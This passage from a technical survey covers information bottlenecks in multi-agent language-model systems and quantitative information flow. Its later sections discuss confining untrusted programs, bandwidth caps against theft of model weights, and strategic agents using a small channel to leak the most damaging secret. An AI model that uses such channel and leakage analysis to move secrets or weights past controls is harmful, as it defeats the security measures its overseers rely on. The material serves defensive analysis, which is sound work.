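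The data processing inequality helps explain this result, since a better predictor cannot restore what the summary omits. But the comparison starts with a weak compressor and an already strong predictor. Accuracy also improved when the researchers replaced a 1-billion-parameter predictor with one of 8 to 70 billion. Whether it is better to improve the compressor or the predictor depends on which one currently limits accuracy.

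The comparison of computation needs similar care. The researchers estimate that moving from the 1.5-billion-parameter compressor to the 7-billion-parameter one added only 1.3% to the computation per summary on LongHealth, because the larger model wrote fewer tokens. That estimate is based on the number of tokens written, but a larger model also needs more computation to read the document.

In a test on 20 research tasks, a predictor divided each task into web searches, compressors summarized the results, and the predictor wrote a report. With GPT-4o as the predictor, compressors of 3 billion parameters achieved 99% of the quality score that GPT-4o reached with uncompressed results, for 26% of the GPT-4o fees, not counting the cost of running the compressors. Larger predictors consistently scored higher in this test, perhaps because planning searches and writing a report are harder than answering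 a question from a summary. Most of the study covers single exchanges between models that do not reason at length before answering, so its conclusions may not apply to longer conversations or newer reasoning models.

### Why an estimate is not a guarantee

Mutual information depends on the probability of every possible pair of document and message, but a sample contains only a few of those pairs. Suppose someone draws 20 pairs of 20-bit records and estimates the mutual information by counting how often each pair occurs. The true value is 20 bits if the two records in a pair are always identical and 0 if they are independent. In both cases the 20 pairs will almost certainly all be different, so counting gives 4.3 bits.

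He and colleagues avoid counting by using the probabilities that a language model assigns, but models with 1 to 3 billion parameters sometimes gave high probabilities to nonsense. The researchers therefore mostly used a larger model from another family to calculate p(z|x). Changing that model shifted all the estimates on LongHealth up or down by a constant amount. The ranking of compressor sizes stayed the same, but the number of bits depended on which model scored the summaries. The researchers call their estimator unbiased, although an estimate that cannot exceed 4.3 bits must be too low on average whenever the true value is higher.

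More documents would raise the cap only slowly. An estimate of 20 bits would need at least a million documents, and each additional bit would double that number. Zhang and Emu cite earlier work on the general problem, which found that sample size limits any lower bound on mutual information that holds for every distribution, and that more flexible estimators trade bias against variance. In their own audit, they measure only how much a message reveals about whether the sender's answer is correct. This is at most 1 bit, which a modest sample can estimate, and they compare the result with what they get after shuffling the labels.

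Both studies provide evidence that at least some information got through, but limiting what a model can pass on requires an upper bound, which a low estimate does not provide. An estimate also describes only the documents and behaviour in the sample. If a compressor treats one document in a thousand differently, a random sample of 20 has a 98% chance of containing none of them. The 1,100-bit ceiling still applies to a 64-token message about such a document.

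## Whether dividing a task among agents loses information

A summary can omit details that no later model can restore, so agents that exchange summaries may do worse than one agent that reads everything. Tran and Kiela (2026) formalize this idea in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context available to a single agent, and M the messages that a multi-agent system computes from C. Then Y → C → M is a Markov chain, so I(Y;M) ≤ I(Y;C). The best predictor that sees only M also errs at least as often as the best predictor that sees C, because an agent with C could generate the messages itself.

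Tran and Kiela conclude that a single agent uses information more efficiently than a multi-agent system with the same reasoning budget, provided the single agent makes perfect use of its context. They expect multi-agent systems to perform as well when the single agent uses its context badly or when the multi-agent system gets more computation.

### A test with equal reasoning budgets

They tested this on multi-hop questions from two datasets, FRAMES and MuSiQue. These questions require several linked facts, such as the birthplace of a film's director, and the MuSiQue questions all needed four steps. The models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each system had a total budget of 100 to 10,000 thinking tokens. The budget counted intermediate reasoning but not prompts or final answers.

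The single agent could spend the whole budget in one call. Five multi-agent systems had to divide it:

- Sequential: a planner splits the question into steps, each agent passes its result to the next, and an aggregator gives the final answer.
- Subtask-parallel: agents work on separate parts of the question at the same time.
- Parallel-roles: two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic all work on the full question.
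- Debate: two agents answer independently and then criticize each other's answers.
- Ensemble: several agents answer independently and a judge picks one answer.

The table gives average accuracy across the four models and two datasets.

| System | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 29.0% | 39.0% | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Sequential | 36.4% | 37.6% | 37.9% | 38.7% |
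| Subtask-parallel | 32.2% | 34.2% | 36.9% | 39.9% |
| Parallel-roles | 36.3% | 36.5% | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Debate | 37.0% | 38.0% | 38.8% | 42.0% |
| Ensemble | 28.0% | 31.0% | 33.3% | 42.0% |

With budgets of 500 tokens or more, the single agent had the highest average. Its lead over the best multi-agent system peaked at 3 percentage points with 1,000 tokens and had almost disappeared by 10,000. But the single agent often stopped well before the limit. At 10,000 tokens, the single DeepSeek agent answered 41.7% of the MuSiQue questions correctly using an average of 724 thinking tokens, while debate used 2,506 and scored 36.0%.

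The single agent did not always score highest. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% on MuSiQue against 41.9% for the single agent, although a prompt telling the single agent to consider several interpretations before answering raised its score to 45.5%. The published confidence intervals are unreliable for judging such differences, because a few do not contain their own scores. For example, one score of 22.6% has an interval of 22.9% to 23.5%.

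At 100 tokens, four of the five multi-agent systems beat the single agent, and debate led by 8 points. Tran and Kiela discount this result because no system can produce useful reasoning with so few tokens. From their data, the budgets also appear to have been unequal. A thinking budget is only a guide for Gemini models, and at 100 tokens on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Pro's visible reasoning averaged 391 words in the sequential system and 124 words as a single agent. The sequential system's lead at this budget averaged about 13 points with the two Gemini models but only 2 points with the other two models, which had a strict limit.

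### Ideal predictors and real models

The data processing inequality compares ideal predictors, which have unlimited computing power. It cannot explain the differences in this experiment, because the multi-agent systems did not have to lose any information. According to the published prompts, the agents received a question without source documents, and the final agent in every multi-agent system saw the original question as well as the messages. Since each question has one fixed answer, an ideal predictor would score 100% in either that agent's position or the single agent's.

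The results are therefore evidence about how well real models use a limited amount of reasoning. Tran and Kiela's error analysis supports this reading. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, only the single agent was right on 124 of the 1,175 MuSiQue questions, and only the sequential system was right on 72. On those 72, the sequential system considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent did, and its reasoning contained the correct answer in 42% of cases, compared with 13% for the single agent. On the other 124, the sequential system tended to drift from the question. In 23 of them, its reasoning contained the correct answer but its final response did not.

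The argument also requires that the single agent can read everything the messages are based on. Suppose one agent in a group can search a medical database that the single agent cannot open. That agent's messages then contain information from outside C, so Y → C → M is no longer a Markov chain. Giving the single agent the same access would restore the argument, but that may be impossible if the data are confidential or too large to move.

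### When one agent uses its context badly

Language models often overlook relevant information in a long context. Tran and Kiela represent this by replacing C with a damaged version, C̃, which is all the single agent can effectively use. The data processing inequality gives I(Y;C̃) ≤ I(Y;C) and I(Y;M) ≤ I(Y;C), but it does not determine whether C̃ or M is more informative about Y.

For example, suppose an answer depends on four facts, one in each quarter of a long file. An agent that reads the whole file notices each fact with probability 60%, so it finds all four about 13% of the time. If four agents each read one quarter, notice the fact in it with probability 90%, and pass it on to a final agent, that agent receives all four facts about 66% of the time. The four agents' messages contain less information than the file but more than the single agent gets out of it.

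Tran and Kiela gave Qwen3-30B 1,000 thinking tokens for each MuSiQue question and corrupted the context in four ways. The single agent stayed ahead when they masked 30% of the tokens or replaced 30% with random ones, but the sequential system did better at 70%. When they deleted tokens instead, the single agent still had a small lead at the heaviest level. It also stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences.

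The procedure in their appendix corrupts the reasoning the model has just written and leaves the question intact, so the experiment imitates an agent with damaged notes. It gives little direct evidence about an agent that must find a few facts in a long document, which is where dividing the reading seems most likely to help.

### More thinking, more samples or more agents

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, objects to the way researchers compare single agents with groups. A group's advantage comes from communication only if its members learn something from one another. The group can also do better because it reasons for longer or makes several independent attempts.

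By this standard, Tran and Kiela's main comparison does not test communication. Each call in their sequential system reads only the question and the earlier outputs of a single chain, so *PACE* classifies the system as one agent thinking for longer. In the results Sajjadi Mohammadabadi extracted from their study, the multi-agent systems averaged 0.7 points below the single agent. Without the sequential system, they averaged 0.2 points above it. Debate, which does involve communication, also averaged 0.2 points above the single agent over all six budgets, but that lead comes entirely from the 100-token budget. At larger budgets, debate averaged about 1.4 points below the single agent.

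*PACE* also contains a more careful version of the information argument. If the agents' private evidence contains no information about the answer beyond what they all share, then neither do their messages to one another, so an ideal reader would do equally well with or without the transcript. As Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out, this does not imply that debate must do worse than a single agent with the same number of tokens. Real models can improve by computing more, and debate is one way to use the extra computation.

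Whether using several agents helps depends on what it is compared with. In one of the nine studies that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a majority vote among the five agents' answers before the debate 74.7%. Across the nine studies, multi-agent systems appeared to beat a single attempt in 123 comparisons, but 53 of those wins disappeared when the systems were compared with several independent samples instead. The nine studies are not representative, since six were skeptical audits of multi-agent systems.

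Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also compared debate with voting on 250 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Five copies debating for three rounds scored 56.7% and used about 19,600 tokens per question. A vote among 16 independent answers scored 58.1% and used about 14,000. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 6.5 points in favour of voting to 3.5 in favour of debate, so debate showed no clear benefit, though a small one is possible.

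### Shorter contexts and lost details

An agent in a group usually reads less than a single agent would, which can protect it from distraction. In *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study the trade-off between this benefit and the loss of details that messages leave out. They prove that a group can reproduce a single agent's output exactly if each member passes on its entire context, because the next member can continue where the single agent would have. In their account, the interesting differences between a group and a single agent arise when messages are shorter than the context.

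They score such messages with the information bottleneck, a standard measure of how well a compressed description keeps what matters. Let C now be the context that one agent has built up, M its message to the next agent, X the next agent's instructions and Y the result that the next agent must produce. The score, which should be as low as possible, is

I(C;M) − β I(M;Y|X).

The first term is the amount of context that the message keeps. The second is the amount of useful information in it, and β sets how much a useful bit is worth. Passing on the full context gives a score of H(C) − β I(C;Y|X). Subtracting the first score from the second gives the gain from using a shorter message:

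gain = H(C|M) − βΔ, where Δ = I(C;Y|X) − I(M;Y|X).

H(C|M) is the context removed, and Δ is the useful information lost. By the data processing inequality, Δ is never negative. Yu and colleagues argue that β is low for weak models, which long contexts easily confuse, and high for strong models, which can find what they need.

The formula counts every removed bit as a benefit, whether or not it would have distracted the next agent. Suppose the context contains 1,000 bits and the next agent needs 10 of them. An empty message removes all 1,000 bits, including the 10 useful ones, so the formula gives a positive gain whenever β is below 100, even though the next agent receives nothing it needs. A positive gain therefore does not guarantee better answers. Yu and colleagues also did not measure β, and they used the structure of each task to judge how much a good message would have to contain.

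Their experiments compare two systems that follow the same plan. In one, every step sees the full context so far. In the other, each step has a separate agent that sees only a message from the previous agent. The table shows how many percentage points the separate agents gained or lost relative to the first system.

| Task | Detail the messages need | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
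| ALFWorld (household tasks) | little | +19.4 | +15.7 | +2.3 |
| WideSearch (collecting facts) | little | +7.9 | +6.3 | +2.8 |
| TravelPlanner (common-sense checks) | little | +1.1 | +18.3 | +2.8 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | more | +8.0 | +8.6 | −0.3 |
| TravelPlanner (firm constraints) | more | +1.7 | +16.1 | −23.3 |
| WorkBench (office software) | a lot | −0.5 | −8.6 | −1.4 |

The results broadly fit the theory. In ALFWorld, one agent finds an object and only has to tell the next agent where it is. In WorkBench, later steps need exact identifiers, times and email addresses, and separate agents did worse with every model. But some of the differences are tiny. A loss of 0.5 points on WorkBench is one task out of 210.

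Yu and colleagues also deliberately removed necessary details from the messages. On ALFWorld, the largest model's success rate fell from 89.5% to 84.3% when the messages left out the location and state of objects. On WebShop, GPT-4o-mini's success rate fell from 30.3% to 22.5% when the messages contained only the product's name. This is more direct evidence that losing information lowers performance, because the plan and the model stayed the same.

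The gains in the table are harder to interpret because following a plan often made a single agent worse. On WebShop with GPT-4o-mini, the table shows a gain of 8.6 points for separate agents, but they succeeded on 30.3% of tasks, while a single agent without a plan succeeded on 35.3%. With the largest model on ALFWorld, the single agent without a plan also did slightly better than the separate agents, at 90.3% against 89.5%. With the smallest model on ALFWorld, the separate agents did better, at 54.5% against 36.6%.

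### Probabilities or facts

Agents that start with different evidence must communicate, but they may do so badly. In another of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiments, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B had to choose among four candidates. All of them saw four criteria that favoured a wrong candidate. Six other criteria favoured the right one, and each agent saw only two of these. One agent with all the evidence chose correctly 92.5% of the time, while the five agents in debate did so 18.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing. All five agents mentioned all of their private criteria in only 6% of cases.

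Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, distinguish three causes of such failures. The message format may be unable to convey what matters, the sender may leave out relevant evidence, or the receiver may misuse what it gets.

In their first example, a customer orders a connector that comes in two types. One agent knows which type the customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. If the ordered and arrived types are independent, and each is equally likely to be either type, both agents will correctly report a 50% probability of a match, whatever they see. Exchanging these probabilities conveys 0 bits about whether the order is correct. If the agents instead tell each other the types, which takes only one bit each, they can determine whether the order is correct. As in the earlier example of the differing digits, neither fact alone gives any information about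 whether the two match.

To measure the loss, let U be all the private evidence, S the information that the agents share, and P the probabilities that they would report if they calculated perfectly. The loss is

I(Y;U|S,P),

or what the evidence would still reveal about the answer to someone who already has the reports. In the connector example it is 1 bit.

Agents can report probabilities without losing information about the answer if their private observations are independent given the answer and the shared information. Suppose three agents each have a sensor that is right 70% of the time, and all three also see an inspection that is right 75% of the time. Before any evidence, a fault is as likely as not. If all three sensors and the inspection indicate a fault, the inspection alone gives odds of 3 to 1, and each agent's own sensor raises them to 7 to 1. Multiplying the three reports gives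 343 to 1, but this counts the inspection three times. Dividing by 3 twice removes the two extra counts and gives about 38 to 1, a probability of 97.4%. In Chu and Shen's version of this task, two Qwen3.5 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters reported probabilities that gave the exact answer for all 32 patterns of evidence.

The same method failed when the agents had to check whether a product matched an order's connector, capacity and temperature requirements. Combining the reported probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases. Always answering "incompatible" would be right about as often, because each specification has two levels and 46 of the 64 possible combinations are incompatible. When a fixed rule passed on the specifications instead, a language model got all 60 right. Both Qwen models had reported their probabilities exactly, so the errors came from sending probabilities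 rather than specifications.

Chu and Shen then tested whether the formula predicts the size of the penalty. They gave each of two agents a noisy sensor reading and one binary digit, and the xor of the two digits was a further clue. By changing the noise, they created nine settings in which the predicted penalty ranged from 0 to 0.693 nats (1 bit). They measured the penalty as the log probability that a model gave the correct outcome after seeing all the evidence, minus the log probability that the combined reports gave it. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the measured penalty was within 0.020 nats of the prediction in every setting.

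The 9-billion-parameter model matched the formula's predictions less closely. In three of the settings, its measured penalty rose from 0.150 to 0.375 nats as the predicted loss fell from 0.393 to 0.074, because it made mistakes both in estimating probabilities and in reading the full evidence. The formula gives the loss for agents that calculate perfectly, so a weaker model's errors can hide that loss.

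### Asking before answering

Sometimes the sender has the right fact but does not know that anyone needs it. Suppose one agent holds a table of K binary entries, such as whether each error code means a machine needs repair. Another agent knows which code has appeared, and a reader must find the table's entry for that code.

If the agent with the table must speak first, it has to prepare for every possible question. A reader who could answer any question without error could reconstruct the whole table, so the message must contain K bits if all tables are equally likely. Allowing a few errors shortens the message only slightly. If the reader is wrong a fraction δ of the time, the message must still give an average of at least 1 − h(δ) bits about each entry, or K(1 − h(δ)) bits in total if the entries are independent. With 64 entries and 1% error, the total is 59 bits.

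If the other agent first states the code, that takes about log₂ K bits and the reply takes one more, for a total of 7 bits with 64 entries. Nearly all the extra bits in the first case are answers the other agent does not need. The needed answer is a single bit in both cases, so a bound based only on the information in the answer would be the same for both.

Chu and Shen tested this with tables of 16 and 64 entries and let the agents deliver only 64 tokens. Both Qwen models answered all 100 questions correctly when the agent with the code spoke first. When a fixed rule sent as much of the table as would fit, they answered 74 correctly. When all the agents could see the code from the start, both methods got all 100 right, so the advantage came from telling the table holder what to send.

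Letting a model choose which entries to send without knowing the code was even less effective. The fixed rule sent seven entries. The larger model sent about five on average and answered 69 questions correctly, while the smaller one sent about three and answered 66. Every entry was equally likely to matter, so being selective could not help.

The shortage of space came from the way the agents wrote the table. With a separate label for each entry, 64 entries took 460 tokens, although the ceiling for a 64-token message is over 1,000 bits. Chu and Shen then tried hexadecimal digits, each representing four entries in an agreed order. This reduced a complete 64-entry table and the code to at most 33 tokens, and the 27-billion-parameter model answered all 50 test questions correctly without any agent having to ask first.

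Compressing a table of 1,024 entries was not always enough for the model to answer correctly. In hexadecimal, the table and the code took 233 to 251 tokens, which fitted within a larger allowance of 256. Both arrived in full, but the model still gave the wrong answer in 3 of 25 cases when it had up to 4,096 tokens for reasoning about the message. With up to 32,768, it answered all 25 correctly, so the errors came from too little computation. It also answered all 25 correctly when the agent with the code spoke first, and the agents then delivered only about 28 tokens.

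For the 1,024-entry tables, however, asking first used about 42,600 tokens of computation per question, roughly eight times as many as sending the whole table with the smaller reasoning allowance, because three models had to run instead of one. The method also depends on the agent with the question passing on the code. Gemma, a smaller model from Google, failed to do this in 32 of 50 exchanges and answered only 35 questions correctly, compared with 37 when a fixed rule sent part of the table. The reader answered correctly in all 16 cases where it received both the code and the right entry.

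## What a limit on bits guarantees about a secret

The bounds that limit how much useful information agents can share on a joint task can also protect a secret. When a component handles a secret, a limit on how much information its messages can carry also limits how much of the secret they can leak.

### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives confidential data to a program that somebody else owns. The customer can see when the program produces wrong results, but will usually not notice if it passes the data to its owner. Lampson asks how to run any such program, even a hostile one, so that it cannot leak the data.

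He first lists the ways the program's behaviour could affect what its owner sees and sorts them into three groups. Storage channels are files and other records that the program can write and an outsider can read. Legitimate channels are outputs that must reach the owner, such as the bill. Covert channels are effects that nobody intended as communication, such as the load the program puts on a shared computer.

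Forbidding a program to call any other program would be enough to confine it, but Lampson rejects this rule as impractical because it would forbid even ordinary requests to the operating system. He would let the program call software that the customer trusts and confine everything else it calls. He also proposes that the customer determine what goes into the legitimate and covert channels. For example, the customer can work out the bill from published prices, so that the program has no influence over the amount. The owner can then accept or refuse the job, as with a purchase order.

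Some channels take too many resources to close. To hide a program's effect on system load, the operating system may have to slow the program down or generate unnecessary disk activity. Accepting some leakage and limiting the channel's capacity takes fewer resources. Lampson estimates that a restricted format would reduce what a bill can carry to a few bits or tens of bits. If the format allows only 16 different bills, each carries at most 4 bits, and 250 bills carry at most 1,000 bits.

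The total leak through a channel is at most its capacity times the number of uses, and the totals for separate channels add up, as the capacities of the links in a cutset do. The number of uses must include every use while the program holds the data. Lampson therefore requires a confined program to keep no memory between jobs, since otherwise every later bill would count towards the limit for the first customer's data.

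Like the cutset bound, the total is only as reliable as the list of channels. Lampson doubted that anyone could find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

### A cap of 10 gigabytes a day

Suppose a company stores a neural network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, in a 2-terabyte file, and all the routes out of the computers holding the file can together carry at most 10 gigabytes a day. The file then takes at least 200 days to leave, or 50 if it compresses to a quarter of its size. A 256-bit encryption key is only 32 bytes long, so it can leave in about 0.3 milliseconds, even if the daily limit is spread evenly over the day. More than 300 million such keys could leave in one day.

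The cap limits information content, whatever the size of the file. For a receiver who must end up with an exact copy, the minimum average time is

days ≥ H(file | what the receiver already has) / daily cap.

If a known program generated the 2-terabyte file from a 256-bit seed, as in the earlier pseudorandom generator example, the cap would protect the file no better than it protects the key. Compression can show that a file contains less information than its size suggests, but a file that doesn't compress may still have a shorter description that the compression program failed to find. The figures of 200 and 50 days are therefore the times needed to send two particular versions of the file. To guarantee a minimum time, the company would need separate evidence about the file's entropy and would have to decide whether an approximate copy would be nearly as damaging as an exact one.

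A cap is more useful if someone is watching the traffic. If the company notices and stops a theft within five days, at most 50 gigabytes will have left, or 2.5% of the uncompressed file.

The AI company Anthropic announced controls of this kind in May 2025, when it released the language model Claude Opus 4 with precautions called AI Safety Level 3. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls, which restrict the flow of data out of the systems that hold model weights. The weights are so large that stealing them would take an unusual amount of bandwidth, which security systems can detect and block.

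Anthropic called the controls experimental. It expected the limits to become low enough over time that even an attacker with extensive access to its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out undetected. It also said it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection. Neither this report nor the shorter announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, gives a figure for the limit. The ASL-3 security standard covers attacks by criminal groups, corporate spies and insiders without access to the systems that process the weights, but not attacks by sophisticated insiders or by state programs that specifically target the company.

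Anthropic's first Risk Report under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, has a section on weight security. According to a commentary on the website rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), AI systems' offensive hacking abilities were the main reason for changes in the August report, including those in its appendix on weight security. This coverage doesn't show how strict the bandwidth limits are now, and the description from May 2025 may be out of date.

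### Why average leakage can mislead

Secrets as short as a key need a different kind of guarantee, because even a small leak may be a large part of them. The average number of bits leaked is a poor guide to the danger. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, demonstrates this with two programs that handle a uniformly random secret, which here has 64 binary digits:

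- Program A outputs the whole secret if its last three digits are all 0. Otherwise it outputs the number 1.
- Program B always outputs the last nine digits.

Both programs are deterministic, so the mutual information between the secret and the output is just the entropy of the output. Program A reveals all 64 bits one time in eight. The rest of the time it reveals only that the last three digits are not all 0, which is worth log₂(8/7) bits. The average is

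(1/8) × 64 + (7/8) × log₂(8/7) ≈ 8.17 bits.

Someone who sees the output of program A can name the secret at least an eighth of the time, while someone who sees the output of program B has almost no chance of naming it. Program B is still the worse of the two by the number of bits leaked, which is 9.

| Measure | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 8.17 bits | 9 bits |
| Average number of guesses needed | 7.1 × 10¹⁸ | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ |
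| Chance that the first guess is right | 1 in 8 | 1 in 3.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Min-entropy leakage | 61 bits | 9 bits |

The average number of guesses is misleading for the same reason. Program A usually leaves an enormous number of possible secrets, and these cases dominate the average, but they don't protect the secret in the remaining eighth of cases.

Fano's inequality also gives nearly the same bound for both programs. It puts the error probability at no less than 86% for program A, where the true value is 87.5%, and no less than 85% for program B, where an error is nearly certain. Smith concludes that no general strengthening of the inequality could distinguish the programs, because it is already almost exact for program A.

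### Min-entropy leakage

Smith's alternative starts from the chance of guessing correctly in one attempt, which he calls vulnerability. Before any output, an observer's best guess about a secret X is its likeliest value, so

V(X) = max P(x), over all values x.

After seeing an output Y, the observer picks the likeliest value given that output. The average chance of success is

V(X|Y) = Σ P(y) max P(x|y),

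where the sum runs over the outputs y and each maximum is over x. Min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the ratio:

min-entropy leakage = log₂ ( V(X|Y) / V(X) ).

Each bit of this leakage doubles the observer's chance of guessing the secret correctly. If the program is deterministic and every secret is equally likely, the leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outputs, because the observer would guess correctly for exactly one secret per output. Program B has 2⁹ outputs and leaks 9 bits. Program A has 2⁶¹ + 1 outputs and leaks almost exactly 61 bits.

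A limit on an observer's chance of guessing the secret in one try also limits the chance with several, because m guesses succeed with at most m times the chance of one. If an intruder would have a real chance with 1,000 guesses, the best single guess has at least a thousandth of that chance.

Programs with the same min-entropy leakage can pose different threats. Smith compares program A with one that always reveals everything except the last three bits, which also leaks 61 bits. If the observer gets eight guesses, the second program is much worse, because eight are always enough to find the secret. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, program A may be worse, because the observer can tell from its output when it is safe to guess.

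The measure also has to cover every use of a program, because repeated outputs can combine in different ways. Suppose a 20-bit code is uniformly random. One test checks whether the code equals a chosen number, and another checks whether it is less than or equal to a chosen number. Each test has two possible answers and leaks 1 bit when used once. After 20 equality tests, the chance of guessing the code is only about 1 in 50,000, because each test can single out just one value. Twenty well-chosen comparisons identify the code, because each one halves the possibilities. Multiplying capacity by the number of uses gives 20 bits in both cases, which is exact for the comparisons but far too high for the equality tests.

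### Choosing what counts as a gain

*Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) introduced g-leakage for cases where an observer needs to guess only part of the secret, one of its properties, or a value close to it. The user of the measure first specifies a gain function g(w,x), the observer's gain from action w when the secret is x. In the original definition, gains range from 0 to 1.

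Let G₀ be the observer's best expected gain without a message, and G₁ the best expected gain with one:

G₀ = max over w of Σ P(x) g(w,x)

G₁ = Σ P(y) × [ max over w of Σ P(x|y) g(w,x) ].

The outer sum in G₁ is over messages y, and the other sums are over secrets x. The g-leakage is log₂(G₁/G₀). The g-leakage equals min-entropy leakage if the gain is 1 for naming the secret exactly and 0 otherwise.

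A gain function can also represent the value of a partial copy. After 199 days under the 10-gigabyte cap, a thief could have all but 0.5% of the 2-terabyte file. If the file is uniformly random and only an exact copy counts, the gain is practically zero, because the thief would have to guess the missing 80 billion bits. If the gain is the fraction of the file recovered, it is more than 99%.

### The multiplication theorem

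The person protecting a secret rarely knows what an intruder wants or how likely the intruder thinks each possibility is. One result holds in every case. If a message has N possible values and gains are never negative, then

G₁ ≤ N × G₀.

To prove this, suppose Alice receives the message and follows the best possible rule for acting on it. Bob receives nothing, so he picks one of the N possible values at random and applies Alice's rule to it. Whatever the real message is, Bob picks the same value with probability 1/N, and then he gains exactly what Alice does. Otherwise he gains at least 0. His expected gain is therefore at least G₁/N. It also cannot exceed G₀, because he has no message, so G₁ is at most N × G₀.

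The formulas lead to the same result. Since P(y)P(x|y) = P(x)P(y|x),

G₁ = Σ max Σ P(x) P(y|x) g(w,x).

Replacing each P(y|x) with 1 can only raise the total, because no gain is negative. Each of the N terms in the outer sum then becomes G₀.

Bob's strategy needs little more computation than Alice's. The theorem therefore also covers observers with limited computing power, provided G₀ and G₁ refer to observers with the same abilities. Suppose someone who cannot break an encryption method has one chance in a million of guessing the text of an encrypted message. A one-bit hint can raise that chance to at most two in a million, even if the person who chose the hint has read the text.

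N must count every distinguishable outcome, including silence and differences in timing. For a series of k messages with N values each, the factor is Nᵏ. G₀ must be what the observer could gain using everything they already know, such as a shared key.

For noisy channels, there is a sharper version. Instead of replacing P(y|x) with 1, replace it with its largest value over all secrets x. The factor N becomes

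Σ max P(y|x),

where the sum is over outputs y and each maximum is over x. The logarithm of this factor is the channel's min-capacity. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2014), in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, refer to this limit on g-leakage as the "Miracle Theorem", since one number covers every gain function and every set of prior probabilities.

A link that flips a binary digit 11% of the time has a factor of 0.89 + 0.89 = 1.78. Someone guessing a fair bit over this link improves by exactly that factor, from 50% to 89%. The link's Shannon capacity is about 0.5 bit, which would give a factor of only 2^0.5 = 1.41. Shannon capacity therefore cannot replace min-capacity in the theorem for noisy links. For error-free links, the two are equal.

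The limit also covers facts that the component never handled. A program that reads a woman's genetic test may reveal something about her sister, because their genes are similar. The sister's genes, the woman's test and the program's output form a Markov chain. Alvim and colleagues prove that the capacity of the channel from the test to the output limits this indirect leakage, however the sister's genes and the test are related. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) derives a precise formula for this kind of leakage between two correlated quantities.

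### What the factor does and does not promise

A factor of 2 may be trivial or decisive, depending on the starting point.

| Best chance without a message | Limit after 1 bit | Limit after 10 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2⁶⁴ | 1 in 2⁶³ | 1 in 2⁵⁴ |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | 2% | 100% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% |

The last row covers a yes-or-no fact whose two answers are equally likely. One bit doubles the chance of guessing it correctly, from 50% to 100%.

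Alvim and colleagues show that the same amount of leakage can be harmless against one intruder and give another everything they want. A database holds random 10-bit passwords for 1,000 users, and a program reveals one randomly chosen user's name and password. For an intruder who wants the entire database, the chance of guessing it rises from 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 1 in 2⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is still hopeless. For an intruder who wants any one password, the chance rises from 1 in 1,024 to certainty. Both chances grow by a factor of 1,024, so both g-leakages are 10 bits.

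The sharper theorem gives exactly this factor. The program has 1,024,000 possible outputs, one for each combination of user and password, but each has a probability of at most 1/1,000. Counting outputs alone would allow a factor of about a million.

Alvim and colleagues therefore also study the difference G₁ − G₀, called additive leakage. If gains are amounts of money, this difference is what the message is worth to an intruder, who can compare it with the cost of an attack. But the difference can also mislead someone who doesn't know the starting point. In their example, a rise from 0.000001 to 0.300001 is far more significant than a rise from 0.4 to 0.7, although both are increases of 0.3.

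The theorem also requires gains that are never negative. Suppose a gambler wins $1 for calling a fair coin correctly and loses $1 for calling it wrongly. The best expected gain is $0 without information and $1 with one bit that reveals the outcome, and no multiple of $0 reaches $1. Measuring each payoff from the worst one, which here means adding $1, solves the problem. The expected gains become $1 and $2, and the factor is 2 again.

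G₁ is an average over all possible messages, so the theorem does not limit what a particular message can reveal. Smith considers an election in which each voter is equally likely to choose either of two candidates and officials publish only the totals. With six voters, the published result has seven possible values, and the chance of guessing every vote correctly rises from 1/64 to 7/64. But if one candidate gets all six votes, the result reveals how everybody voted.

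By Bayes' rule, a single message that arrives with probability q can multiply the probability of any fact by at most 1/q. A unanimous result for a given candidate reaches this limit, since it has probability 1/64 and multiplies the probability of the correct list of votes by 64. A rare message can therefore reveal a lot even when there are few possible messages.

The factor applies to an ordinary average of gains. *An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow* (2024) shows that it can be larger for observers who weigh outcomes differently. If a cautious observer values a prospect at the square of the average square root of the gain, an even chance of winning 1 is worth 0.25, and certainty of winning 1 is worth 1. One bit that turns the even chance into certainty therefore multiplies the value by 4. The average square root only doubles, as the theorem requires,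 but squaring it turns that factor of 2 into 4.

### Limited bits and limited harm

Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that strategic agents may use a small capacity to leak the most damaging fact, so a limit on leaked bits need not limit harm.

The multiplication theorem holds whichever fact the sender chooses, because the proof makes no assumption about how the message depends on the secret. To apply it to harm, let g(w,x) be the damage done by action w when the truth is x. G₀ is then the most expected damage the receiver can do without a message, and a message with N values raises this to at most N × G₀. This limit holds whatever the receiver's motives, since no receiver can do more expected damage than one who is trying to do as much as possible.

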